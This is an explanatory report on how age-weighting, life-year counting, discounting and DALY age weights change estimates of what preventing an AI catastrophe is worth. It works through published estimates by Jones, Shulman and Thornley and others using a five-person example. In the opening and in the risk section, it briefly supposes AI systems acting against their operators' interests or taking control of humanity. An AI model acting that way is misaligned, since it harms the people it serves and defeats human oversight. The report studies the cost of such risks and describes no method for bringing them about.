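# How age-weighting and fair-innings arguments affect the value of preventing an AI catastrophe

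## What is counted when a disaster kills people of every age?

An AI catastrophe is an event caused by advanced artificial intelligence that kills billions of people of all ages, or everyone. People worry that AI systems could become more capable than the people who run them and act against those people's interests, or that someone could use such systems to kill on a scale no earlier weapon allowed. How much it is worth spending to make this less likely is partly a question for economists, who already have methods for valuing reductions in deaths from dirty air or dangerous roads. Those methods include conventions about age, many of which were developed for policies that mainly help small children or the old. The value of such policies depends heavily on whether a death at 5 counts for more than a death at 65. It is less clear that the conventions matter as much when people of every age die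 together.

The simplest method is to count deaths, so that each victim adds one to the total regardless of age. Another is to count life-years, the years each victim would otherwise have lived. A 5-year-old's death then adds about seventy and a 65-year-old's fewer than twenty. Analysts can also weight each year by the health the person would have had, how far in the future it falls, or the person's age at the time. *Valuing “Lives Saved” vs. “Life-Years Saved”* (2008), a blog post, quotes a report sent in by the economist James Hammitt, according to which environmental and transport policy has often used lives saved, while medicine, vaccination and disease screening have tended to use life-years.

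Any change in a person's risk of dying shifts their survival curve, the chance that they will still be alive at each later age. *Valuing Changes in Mortality Risk* (Hammitt, 2007) treats lives saved and life-years saved as two summaries of that same shift. But the choice of summary affects how much a cut in risk for people of one age is worth relative to a cut for people of another, as *Valuing Mortality Risk*, from the Harvard Center for Health Decision Science, points out.

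### From small risks to a price per life

Economists usually start from the value of a statistical life (VSL), the total a group would pay for small cuts in risk that together prevent one expected death. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives an example in *Mortality Risk Valuation*. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100, on average, to lower their own chance of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. That would prevent one expected death among them, and their VSL would be the total they would pay, 100,000 × $100, or $10 million. The VSL is not what any of them would pay to escape certain death, and the EPA stresses that it does not put a price on any particular person's life.

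Real estimates vary widely, mostly with income. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) puts the world average VSL for 2024 at 3.76 million international dollars, a unit adjusted for what money buys in each country. That figure comes from scaling an American VSL of 13.4 million in proportion to national income per head.

Dividing a VSL among the years at stake gives the value of a statistical life-year (VSLY). The division has a wrinkle, because the years lie in the future and economists discount the future: they count each coming year for a little less than the one before it, by a fixed yearly percentage called the discount rate. Kniesner and Viscusi (2024), in *A Tale of the Tails*, therefore divide by the *discounted* number of remaining years. With a discount rate r and L years left, their formula is

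VSLY = r × VSL / (1 − (1 + r)^(−L)).

An American aged 40 has about 39 years left, or 22.8 years when discounted at 3% a year. Dividing a VSL of $10 million by 22.8 gives about $438,000 per year of life, whereas dividing by 39 would give about $256,000. This method assumes that a year is worth the same to a person throughout life, and Pega and colleagues warn that such conversions rest on restrictive assumptions that may not hold in practice.

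Two other units also account for health. A quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) is one year of life multiplied by a health score, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead, so ten years at a score of 0.7 equal seven QALYs. Kniesner and Viscusi note that the QALY has recently fallen out of favour because it implicitly penalises people with disabilities. The disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), the unit used in global burden-of-disease studies, is one year of healthy life lost to early death or disability. Early versions of the DALY gave extra weight to the years of young adulthood.

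The total also depends on whose years are counted. On a person-affecting view, as the term is used here, only people who already exist count. Someone who also counts the people who would have been born later will put a far larger value on preventing extinction, and the age of today's population will barely affect that value. For anyone who leaves future generations out, the loss consists only of the remaining years of people alive today, which is why conventions about age matter.

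### Five people for eight billion

To keep the arithmetic simple, this report uses five people to represent humanity, each standing for a fifth of it. They are aged 5, 20, 30, 45 and 65 and have 70, 56, 47, 34 and 17 years left to live, respectively. In the catastrophe, all five die at once. The example and every result computed from it are this report's own illustrations, not published estimates.

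The ages fit current data fairly well. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) put the world's population at 8.2 billion in 2024. Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* lists the UN projection for July 2026 as 8.30 billion, so each of the five stands for about 1.66 billion people. If that population is sorted by age and divided into fifths, the median ages of the fifths are roughly 6, 19, 32, 47 and 66.

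The UN life table for 2026, which the statistics site GeoRank reproduces, gives 71.4, 57.3, 48.0, 34.3 and 17.9 years left at the example's five ages, or 228.9 in all. The example's total of 224 is therefore about 2% too low. But most of the example's people are also slightly too young. The table's figures for ages 6, 19, 32, 47 and 66 add up to 224.7, so the two errors nearly cancel. Applying the life table to every five-year age group in Visic's data gives a mean of 44.8 years left per person, the same as the example's mean to one decimal place.

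A more serious weakness, which the example shares with the life table, is that it applies one year's death rates to a whole lifetime and allows for no later change in them, as GeoRank explains. If medicine keeps improving, today's 5-year-old probably has more than 70 years left, while the 65-year-old's 17 would change much less. The example therefore probably understates how much of the loss falls on the young. It is also a world average. The median age is about 50 in Japan and 18 in Nigeria, according to Visic, so a government that counted only its own citizens would need a different five people.

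The baselines follow directly. Counting deaths, the loss is 5. Counting life-years, it is 70 + 56 + 47 + 34 + 17 = 224. For discounted life-years the example uses a continuous rate of 3%, under which a moment of life t years from now counts for e^(−0.03t) of a moment today, or about half once t reaches 23. Adding up those fractions over L remaining years gives

(1 − e^(−0.03L)) / 0.03,

which for L = 70 is (1 − 0.122) / 0.03, or 29.3. The five together have about 116 discounted years, a mean of 23.2. (Kniesner and Viscusi's formula, which discounts once a year, would make it 115.)

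| Age | Years left | Discounted years | Share of deaths | Share of life-years | Share of discounted life-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70 | 29.3 | 20% | 31.3% | 25.2% |
| 20 | 56 | 27.1 | 20% | 25.0% | 23.3% |
| 30 | 47 | 25.2 | 20% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| 45 | 34 | 21.3 | 20% | 15.2% | 18.3% |
| 65 | 17 | 13.3 | 20% | 7.6% | 11.5% |
| **All five** | **224** | **116.2** | **100%** | **100%** | **100%** |

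Scaled up to 8.30 billion people, that is about 372 billion life-years, or 193 billion after discounting.

Discounting narrows the gap between ages. The 5-year-old has more than four times as many years left as the 65-year-old but only 2.2 times as many discounted years, because the child's extra years are the most distant and so are discounted the most. A high enough discount rate would bring the shares back to almost 20% each, as if each death counted equally. At 3%, even an endless life comes to only 33.3 discounted years (1/0.03), and the 5-year-old already has 29.3.

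### Shares and totals

The drop from 224 to 116 does not by itself show that discounting halves the value of keeping everyone alive, because the unit has changed and the price per unit should change with it.

Suppose the five have an average VSL of $10 million, the round number from the EPA's example. Counted as deaths, the catastrophe costs $50 million. If an analyst prices life-years instead, and sets the price so that the average VSL across the five stays at $10 million, the total is still $50 million but divides very differently among the ages. Each undiscounted year is then worth $223,000, which puts the 5-year-old's death at $15.6 million and the 65-year-old's at $3.8 million. With discounted years, the price rises to about $430,000 per year, and the two deaths come to $12.6 million and $5.7 million.

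A convention about age can change how the loss is divided between young and old, and it can change the total. For a disaster that spares no age group, only the total affects how much prevention is worth, because nobody can buy protection from universal death for 5-year-olds alone. Kniesner and Viscusi reach a similar position on ordinary regulation. They write that even if the VSL differs a great deal from person to person, an average VSL reflects what society would pay when the effects spread broadly across the population. The effects of an AI catastrophe would be about as broad as possible. The same reasoning covers an event that killed, say, four in ten people at every age, but not a slow collapse that killed the frail first. The average can mislead where a risk falls mainly on people with few years left, and *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card* acknowledges that the total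 cost may then be lower.

The total does sometimes change, for example when the VSL comes from someone unrepresentative. Much of the evidence on the VSL concerns middle-aged workers; in one representative study that Kniesner and Viscusi cite, the average worker was just under 41. If $10 million is the VSL of the example's 45-year-old, a discounted year is worth $469,000 and the catastrophe costs $54.5 million. If it is the VSL of the 30-year-old, the catastrophe costs $46.1 million. The first total is nearly a fifth higher than the second, and a reader might not notice that the analyst chose whose VSL to use.

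Another way is for the price of a year to be fixed beforehand, as when a health service sets a limit on what it will pay per QALY, while the weights on the years average less than one. Health weights average less than one. GeoRank quotes a World Health Organization estimate of 62.1 healthy years at birth, against a life expectancy of 73.8, and of 14 healthy years at age 60, against 21.7 in the life table. The figures come from different agencies, so the ratios are rough, but they suggest that adjusting for health removes about a sixth of a newborn's expected years and more than a third of a 60-year-old's. The total falls by a fraction between these two, probably closer to a sixth because the young hold most of the years, and the young account for an even larger share of what remains.

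Giving a person less weight can lower the total by at most that person's share in the table. Leaving out the 65-year-old entirely, which is harsher than anything a regulator would propose, removes 7.6% of the life-years, 11.5% of the discounted life-years and 20% of the deaths. Leaving out the 5-year-old would remove 31% of the life-years. There is no such limit on giving people *more* weight, so a convention that gives the young extra weight needs closer scrutiny than one that gives the old less.

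Each age group's share of the total matters again when money spent on preventing the catastrophe could have gone to something that helps one age group more. To match saving all five people, a programme that saves only 65-year-olds would have to prevent 5 deaths if we count lives, 13.2 if we count life-years, and 8.7 if we count discounted life-years. For a programme that saves only 5-year-olds, the figures are 5, 3.2 and 4.0. Counting life-years instead of lives therefore strengthens the case for AI safety relative to care for the old, but weakens it relative to childhood vaccines. The choice of count does not affect the comparison with asteroid defence, which also protects every age. It could matter when the alternative is launching advanced AI sooner, if that would lengthen some people's lives more than others'.

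## What is preventing an AI catastrophe worth to people alive today?

Several researchers have estimated how much a country should spend to make an AI catastrophe less likely, counting only the interests of people alive today. The estimates run to hundreds of billions of dollars for the United States alone. Each also includes an assumption about age that the researchers mostly don't discuss.

### One selfish American

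In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) compares AI risk to the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States gave up about 4% of its GDP to deal with a disease that threatened to kill roughly 0.3% of people. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so perhaps it deserves a similar effort. To test this idea, Jones imagines a representative American who cares about nobody else.

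This person has an income y, spends x of it on AI safety and consumes the rest, c. After ten years comes a one-time risk, δ(x), that everyone dies. If everyone survives, the person goes on to enjoy a remaining life worth V, which a factor β discounts to the present. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) β V,

where u is the satisfaction that consumption brings. Future generations appear nowhere in the formula.

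At the best choice, one more dollar does as much good in safety as it would in consumption. Jones rearranges that condition into

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here s is the share of income that goes to safety, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so with a VSL of $10 million, v is about 180. Jones takes 0.01 as a cautious guess for η and 1% for δ. The right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, so s is a little under 2% of income.

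A fuller answer depends on how well safety spending works, which nobody knows. Jones assumes that no amount of money can remove half of the 1% risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest, taking the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Further spending does less and less. On those inputs, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones gives the same figure in a longer draft from March 2025, along with these variations:

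| Change to the baseline | Share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% |
| VSL of $15 million | 20.2% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Catastrophe in 5 years | 16.9% |
| Catastrophe in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Halving the value of life and halving the risk both give 8.3%, because the two appear in the equation only as a product. A method of weighting life by age that halved the value of everyone's remaining life would therefore have the same effect as halving the estimated risk.

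Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly drawn inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, though it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was tiny or the spending hardly reduced it. The abstract of the published chapter gives a more cautious conclusion, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year makes sense in most of the cases Jones considers, and omits both the 15.8% and the 8.3%. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, still reports an average of just over 8%.

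### A problem with the percentages

The percentages look too high for the inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years costs more than a year and a half of GDP. Jones values removing *all* of the avoidable risk at only 60% of one year's GDP, and the spending removes just two-thirds of that risk, so no selfish person would choose to spend that much.

Jones seems to count ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption when calculating the cost. If the person has to pay for all ten years, the same equation gives an optimum of zero for a 1% risk, because the first dollar buys about 42 cents' worth of safety. The optimum is 8.3% of GDP for a 5% risk and 15.8% for a 10% risk, and the latter is the draft's baseline figure for a 1% risk. Justifying spending of even 1% of GDP a year would require a risk of about 2.6%, or safety work that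 achieves more per dollar than Jones assumes.

This weakens the conclusion less than it might seem to, because Jones chose a risk of 1% to be conservative. The draft cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. The rough reasoning in Jones's abstract also avoids the problem. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to someone with a VSL of $10 million, and $100,000 spread over two decades is 5% to 6% of GDP per head each year. But this is an upper limit, because it assumes the money would remove the whole risk.

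The correction makes the value of life matter more. With a 5% risk and all ten years of cost included, halving the value of a statistical life cuts optimal spending from 8.3% of GDP to 0.6%. When a programme is only just worth its cost, changing the convention for valuing life can be enough to make it not worth funding.

### Everyone is forty

Jones's representative American is 40 years old and has 40 years left to live. Jones assumes the catastrophe comes in ten years, when this person will have 30 years left, and so multiplies the $10 million by 30/40 to get $7.5 million. Discounting at about 1% a year lowers this further, to roughly 120 years' worth of consumption.

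That step is a life-year calculation, though Jones does not call it one. Jones values each remaining year at $250,000 and subtracts ten years. Counting deaths instead would leave the $10 million unchanged, since one person dies either way. Discounting the years at 3%, as Kniesner and Viscusi do, would reduce it only to about $8.5 million, because discounting gives the last ten of the forty years little weight.

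In Jones's equation, using the full $10 million raises the optimum from 15.8% of GDP to 18.9%. The people in the five-person example have 44.8 years left on average and will have 34.8 in ten years. At Jones's $250,000 per year, the value of a life at the time of the catastrophe would be $8.7 million and the optimum would be 17.4%. (The same three percentages apply to a 10% risk if the cost is counted in full.) Using one 40-year-old to represent everyone is a fairly harmless shortcut, and if anything it understates the loss. It would be less harmless if a year were worth much more at some ages than at others.

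### A government's budget

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, ask what the US government should do if it applies its usual cost-benefit rules. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI. The philosopher Toby Ord has put the risks over the next century at 5% for nuclear war, 3% for engineered pandemics and 10% for AI. Together these come to about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Shulman and Thornley assume that everyone is equally likely to be among the dead. In a world of fewer than 9 billion people, each American would therefore have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe if one occurred, and about a 1% chance of dying in one during the next decade.

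They then list measures that would lower the risk, such as research on AI safety, better protective equipment, prototype vaccines and steps to prevent accidental nuclear war. They expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. For each American that means a cut of about 0.055 points in the chance of dying. The benefit is:

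- 0.055% × 330 million Americans = 181,500 deaths prevented, on average
- 181,500 × $7 million per death = $1.27 trillion
- $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

The last step discounts the benefit at 7% a year for ten years, which nearly halves it. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious inputs throughout. The $7 million is the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, whose central figure was $11.8 million. The 7% is the highest discount rate that the White House's regulatory office told agencies to use.

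In a footnote they repeat the exercise with life-years. A catastrophe that killed every American in 2033 would destroy about 14.58 billion years of life. At $100,000 per year the benefit is

0.001 × 5/9 × 14.58 billion × $100,000 ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $412 billion.

Both calculations use the same catastrophe, the same cut in risk and the same discount rate, and yet the second result is more than a third lower. It would be easy to conclude that this is what happens when one stops treating the old like the young. The five-person example suggests otherwise:

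| Age | Value of a death at $7 million each | Value of a death at $100,000 per year left |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $7.0 million | $7.0 million |
| 20 | $7.0 million | $5.6 million |
| 30 | $7.0 million | $4.7 million |
| 45 | $7.0 million | $3.4 million |
| 65 | $7.0 million | $1.7 million |
| **All five** | **$35.0 million** | **$22.4 million** |

The second total is 64% of the first, the same ratio as $412 billion to $646 billion. At $100,000 per year, only someone with 70 years left is valued at $7 million, so everyone older than the child counts for less and nobody counts for more. If a year were priced at about $156,000, the two totals would be equal. The gap between $646 billion and $412 billion therefore comes from the price Shulman and Thornley used for a year, not from counting years.

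Shulman and Thornley do not claim that $100,000 is the right price. Health researchers in the United States have long cited a threshold of $50,000 per QALY, and they argue that updating it for inflation and growth since 1995 would bring it above $100,000. They also point out that more principled estimates are higher. Kniesner and Viscusi's method gave a higher figure too, $438,000 per discounted year.

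The $412 billion total is only just above the $400 billion cost, though, so changing either of two other conventions would make the package fail the test. The calculation treats every year of life as a full QALY. Adjusting for illness would remove something like a sixth of the years, judging by the World Health Organization figures in the previous section, and leave about $340 billion. Discounting each person's later years at 3% would roughly halve the $412 billion, to a little over $210 billion.

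The measures would fail a cost-benefit test only on the most pessimistic inputs. Shulman and Thornley's best estimate is that they would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which multiplies every benefit figure by five. With that cut, the central VSL and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, more than twenty times the cost. Counting life-years instead of lives changes the result by a factor of about 1.6, much less than the other choices, which move it from $646 billion to $8 trillion.

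### When the catastrophe comes

Jones follows one person, who will be older when the catastrophe comes in ten years, and so reduces the value of that person's life. Shulman and Thornley make no such reduction, which makes sense for a government that counts everyone alive in 2035. That population will be about as young as today's, because babies will have replaced many of those who die in the meantime. But those babies do not exist yet, so their years do not count on a person-affecting view.

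Shulman and Thornley also estimate the effect of leaving out people born after 2025. About 80% of the American life-years at stake in 2035 belong to people who were already alive in 2025, so they multiply $646 billion by 80% to get $517 billion, still more than the cost of the package. This mixes two methods, since the 80% is a share of life-years and the $646 billion is based on a count of deaths. Children under ten would be only about a tenth of the dead in 2035, but they would lose far more than a tenth of the life-years. Counting deaths throughout would therefore exclude about 10% and give roughly $580 billion.

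The five-person example gives a result close to Shulman and Thornley's 80%. For simplicity, the table below assumes that all five live exactly as long as expected unless the catastrophe kills them first.

| Years until the catastrophe | Years lost, from youngest to oldest | Total | Fall in total | Jones's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70, 56, 47, 34, 17 | 224 | – | – |
| 5 | 65, 51, 42, 29, 12 | 199 | 11% | 12.5% |
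| 10 | 60, 46, 37, 24, 7 | 174 | 22% | 25% |
| 20 | 50, 36, 27, 14, 0 | 127 | 43% | 50% |

If a catastrophe comes in ten years rather than now, the loss to people alive today is 20% smaller in Shulman and Thornley's American data, 22% smaller in the example and 25% smaller in Jones's draft. These results are close, given how different the three methods are. Jones's reduction is slightly too large because the average person has more than 40 years left, and because a 65-year-old with 17 years left cannot lose 20.

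Discounting makes the date of the catastrophe matter more. At 3% a year, postponing it by a decade lowers the loss in the example from 116 discounted years to 73, a fall of 37%, because the ten years that everyone gets to live are discounted least. The date makes almost no difference to someone who counts deaths without discounting, since Shulman and Thornley project that only about 6% of Americans alive today will die of other causes within the decade.

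A later catastrophe also shifts the loss towards younger people. The 65-year-old accounts for 7.6% of the life-years lost if the catastrophe happens now, 4.0% if it happens in ten years and none if it happens in twenty. The 5-year-old's share rises from 31% to 34% and then 39%. Giving older people reduced weight therefore matters less when the catastrophe is further off, while the weight given to the years that today's children will live as adults matters more.

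None of these figures allows for the possibility that AI itself will lengthen lives, which Jones gives as one reason to consider a VSL of $15 million.

### Fifty thousand dollars a life

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, used a much lower figure. They valued human extinction at $543.5 trillion to compare the severity of scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems. This is the average of the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, and an estimate of $600 trillion from *Catastrophe*, a 2004 book by the American judge Richard Posner.

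*The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of Posner's book, explains where the $600 trillion comes from. Posner took 6 billion deaths, doubled them to allow for people who would never be born, and valued each at $50,000. He used this specially low value for risks below one in a million, on the theory that people hardly care about such remote dangers. For an asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people, he used $2 million per death.

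Parson finds none of Posner's arguments for the reduction persuasive. Posner argued that studies of risky choices do not cover such tiny risks. Parson replies that they could hardly do so, since even at $5 million per life the sums involved would be a few dollars or less. Posner also argued that people ignore very small risks. Parson answers that people often overestimate them when the danger is unfamiliar, dreaded or beyond their control, which describes AI fairly well.

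Even if Posner was right about asteroids, the $50,000 figure does not apply to AI, because a 1% risk is ten thousand times his threshold. Half of the $600 trillion also represents people who do not exist yet, so it does not estimate the loss to people alive today. With today's 8.3 billion people and the world average VSL of about $3.8 million from Pega and colleagues, the total would be about $31,000 trillion, or 57 times the figure from Stix and colleagues. World wealth is a poor substitute because it measures what people own, not what their lives are worth to them. The error matters little for Stix and colleagues' purpose, which was to place scenarios on a scale where each step is a multiple of the last. In a cost-benefit analysis, however, it would outweigh everything else, including any conceivable adjustment for age.

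The estimates treat age as follows:

| Estimate | Value of a death | Treatment of age |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | $7.5 million in ten years' time | Everyone is 40 now; each year left is worth the same |
| Shulman and Thornley, by deaths | $7 million | All deaths equal; all ages equally at risk |
| Shulman and Thornley, by life-years | $100,000 × years left | All years equal, whatever the person's age or health |
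| Posner, as Stix and colleagues use him | $50,000 | All deaths equal, and a life that never begins counts as one more death |

Only Shulman and Thornley let the value of a death vary with the victim's age, and they do so in a footnote. None of these writers gives a year of life more weight at one age than at another, or asks whether a 65-year-old would pay less than a 40-year-old to avoid the same risk.

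### Paying for large risks

Shulman and Thornley explain that estimates of the VSL are usually based on what people would pay to lower their chance of dying this year by something like 1 in 10,000, as shown by their survey answers, the safety equipment they buy or the extra wages they demand for dangerous jobs. Jones applies the resulting price to a risk a hundred times as large, which gives $100,000, more than annual US GDP per person. The method becomes absurd when applied to certain death, because saving all 330 million Americans would be worth $3,300 trillion, which is more than a century of US GDP and more than anyone could pay.

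Parson notes that in consistent theories of how people value risk, the value of life is constant only up to some level of risk, typically around 1 in 1,000. Above that, the amount people would pay stops rising in proportion to the risk because their means are limited.

This is a good reason to distrust any single number for the cost of human extinction, including the $31,000 trillion above, but a weaker reason to distrust estimates of what a *reduction* in risk is worth. Shulman and Thornley's package lowers each American's chance of dying by about 1 in 1,800, which is below Parson's limit and not very far from the risks in the original studies. Its $400 billion cost comes to about $1,200 per American over ten years, which people can afford, against a discounted benefit of nearly $2,000.

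Jones's spending is far larger, but the model accounts for limited means by making each further dollar of lost consumption hurt more. Losing another dollar hurts someone who already spends 15.8% of income on safety about 1.4 times as much as someone who spends nothing, which effectively reduces the $7.5 million to $5.3 million. Without this feature, the optimum would be higher. We don't know whether real people's reluctance would grow at this pace, because no study has observed a population giving up a sixth of its income to avoid a shared risk. The pandemic is the closest thing to a test, but Jones concedes that it was short and that there is little reason to think the 4% was the right amount.

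### Extinction as a sum of deaths

The economist Judith Chevalier raises a different doubt in *Existential AI risk* (2025), a published comment on Jones's work. To use the VSL, Jones must assume that the loss of all human life is as bad as all the individual deaths added together. Chevalier suspects that societies don't behave as though they believe this, and looks at what they spend on protection against asteroids.

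An asteroid strike, like an AI catastrophe, could kill everyone, and a country that prevents either one also protects other countries. By a generous estimate, the United States has spent $3 billion on finding asteroids and learning to deflect them, including a successful trial in 2022. Chevalier guesses that this has halved a risk of about 2.4 in a million per year. Over ten years, that would lower each American's chance of dying by 1.2 in 100,000, preventing about 4,100 deaths on average in a population of 340 million. The cost is then about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of Jones's $7.5 million.

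The figure is probably too low. Chevalier's 2.4 in a million includes smaller asteroids that would destroy a city, weighted by the chance that they would hit the United States, but the calculation treats them as if they would kill every American. If we count only asteroids large enough to threaten civilisation, which hit about once every 700,000 years, the spending prevented about 2,400 deaths and the price per death prevented rises to about $1.2 million, still only a sixth of what Jones assumes.

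A government that buys protection at $1 million per life shows that it values a life at $1 million or more. To show that it values a life at no more than that, we would need evidence that it turned down further protection at a similar price. There is some evidence that the US government did. In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find, by 2020, 90% of the larger asteroids that pass near Earth, but at first provided hardly any money for the search.

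Chevalier offers two explanations for the low spending. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the deaths, or they may find it hard to think about very small probabilities and so put little pressure on politicians. The second seems more likely, because in a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of Americans called asteroid defence a top priority for NASA and only 9% thought the agency should not do it. Governments also have an incentive to let other countries pay, and countries outside the United States and Europe spend almost nothing. Chevalier expects this problem to be worse with AI, because a country that holds back on AI may also lose money. None of this implies that the lives are worth less, and Chevalier allows that Jones's figures may be right about what countries *ought* to spend.

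There is also a theoretical argument that adding up individual deaths undervalues preventing extinction. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares a person's own death with the extinction of humanity. The two are equally bad for someone purely selfish, but extinction is worse for someone who cares about descendants, because a person who dies ordinarily can leave children behind. Jones's model assumes a selfish representative American, for whom adding up the deaths is correct. Most real people are not purely selfish, so for them the sum is too low. One could argue that it is instead too high, because people pay for safety partly to spare their families grief and hardship, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no one to grieve. But people who want to spare their families grief also want them to live.

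If Chevalier's first explanation were right, it would lower the value of prevention by a factor of six to ten, but the value of saving a young person relative to an old one would stay the same.

### The size of the risk

Every figure so far also depends on how likely the catastrophe is, or on how much spending can change that likelihood. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reviewed scenarios from extinction to extraordinary abundance and found their probabilities still highly uncertain. Little had changed by 2026. Jones told Gilson in January that "we don't quite know what the risk is", and a May lecture on the website of the Australian Treasury (2026) still relied on Ord's older estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of extinction over the coming century. That estimate covers every cause, whereas Shulman and Thornley use Ord's 10% figure for AI alone.

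The survey of AI researchers gives higher probabilities than Jones's baseline, but such answers can be distorted by overconfidence and the framing of the questions, among other problems listed in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, slides by Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Shulman and Thornley mention an earlier survey in which small changes of wording had implausibly large effects. Lashkari also asks whether a cautious government should plan for the highest plausible probability instead of the average. If so, disagreement among experts would be a reason to spend more.

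Estimates of what the money would achieve differ even more. In Jones's baseline, spending a year of American GDP, about $30 trillion, lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect a reduction of at least 0.1 percentage points from $400 billion, which is about thirty times as effective per dollar. Their package also covers pandemics and nuclear war, so the two estimates are not strictly comparable, but the choice between counting lives and counting life-years makes a much smaller difference.

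The surveys and Ord's estimates also cover more than death. In the 2022 survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause either human extinction or humanity's permanent and severe disempowerment. Lashkari also mentions mass unemployment and extreme concentration of power as catastrophes that people might survive. If AI systems took control but let everyone live out their natural lives, the five people in the example would lose none of their 224 years, so a method that counts only deaths or years would put the loss at zero. Multiplying a survey's 5% by the value of everyone's life therefore overstates the expected loss of life, by an amount that depends on how many respondents were thinking of outcomes with survivors.

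## What did the age weights in the DALY do, and what would they do here?

­

The original DALY, developed by the Harvard health economist Christopher Murray in the early 1990s, is the best-known measure that gives a year of life more weight at some ages than at others. The World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO) wanted a single unit for comparing malaria, road accidents, depression and everything else that kills or disables people, and the Global Burden of Disease study reported its results in DALYs. A year lived at 25 counted for about one and a half ordinary years, and a year at 80 for about half of one.

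### The curve

Fox-Rushby (2002), in *Disability Adjusted Life Years (DALYs) for Decision-Making?*, gives the weight on a year lived at age x as

w(x) = C × x × e^(−βx), with C = 0.1658 and β = 0.04.

The weight is zero at birth, rises to a peak of 1.52 at age 25, and then falls. The peak comes at age 1/β, where the increase from x balances the decrease from the exponential term. The weight is above 1 between the ages of about eight and a half and fifty-five and a half.

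| Age | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 40 | 55 | 65 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.16 | 0.68 | 1.11 | 1.52 | 1.34 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

Ten more years of life therefore count as 13.4 weighted years for a 10-year-old and 10.1 for a 50-year-old. The curve keeps falling after 80, so even an endless life would total only 103.6 weighted years.

The constant β sets the shape of the age-weighting curve. Murray chose 0.04 partly through a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer a question, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. Murray also informally polled the study's advisory board, and judged that only values between 0.03 and 0.04 gave a reasonable pattern. At 0.03, the weight would peak at age 33.

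Murray chose the constant C, which sets the height of the age-weighting curve, so that the world's total DALYs lost would be the same with the age weights as without them. The right value depends on the ages at which people fall ill and die, so in principle each country and each year needs its own. WHO used 0.1658 everywhere for convenience, and Fox-Rushby notes that the weighted and unweighted totals for a single country then no longer match.

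Someone who dies at age a with L years left loses the area under the curve between a and a + L. Murray (1994), in *Quantifying the burden of disease*, also discounted future years at 3%. With a discount rate r, the loss is

C e^(ra) / (r + β)² × { [1 + (r + β)a] e^(−(r + β)a) − [1 + (r + β)(a + L)] e^(−(r + β)(a + L)) }.

*Economic Costs Associated with Motorbike Accidents in Kathmandu, Nepal* reproduces Murray's full formula, which has an extra constant, K. Setting K to 1 applies the age weights in full, and setting it to 0 leaves only discounting. Fox-Rushby gives the example of a woman who dies at 45 with a remaining life expectancy of 38.72 years. Her death counts as 20.66 years lost with age weights and discounting, and 22.9 with discounting alone.

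Those 38.72 years come from an idealised life table based on Japan's, which then had the highest life expectancy in the world. Murray applied it to every country so that a death at 40 would count the same in Nairobi as in London. But that rule is for measuring how much ill health exists. Fox-Rushby explains that analysts judging what an intervention achieves should use the years people would really have lived. Preventing a catastrophe is an intervention, so the figures in the five-person example can stay as they are.

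The age weights increased the loss counted when a child dies. They count the years of childhood for less, but a child who dies also loses all the years of young adulthood, which count the most. A 5-year-old's 70 remaining years become 81.2 weighted years, and a newborn's 75 would become 83.0. The weights did reduce the loss counted for illness in childhood, since a year of complete disability around the age of 2 counted for only about a third of a year. *Burden of disease in Thailand* kept the 3% discount rate but rejected the age weights because "children and older people should not be valued less than adults". That objection is fair for older people and sick children, but not for children who die.

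### Murray's reasons and the critics

Fox-Rushby reports two justifications for age weights. The first is that productivity changes with age. Wages rise through early adulthood and later fall, so a theory that values people by what they produce would give more weight to the years when they earn more. The second is that social roles change with age. Between about 20 and 50, people are more likely to have young children or elderly relatives who depend on them, so their illness or death harms others too. Murray's 1994 paper relies on the second justification and describes the curve as reflecting "the dependence of the young and the elderly on adults".

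Murray also had some survey evidence. In a 1993 study, both students and elderly people preferred to be healthy at particular ages. And 116 people from developing countries, who had attended a training course for tuberculosis programme managers, gave their views on the value of preventing a death at different ages.

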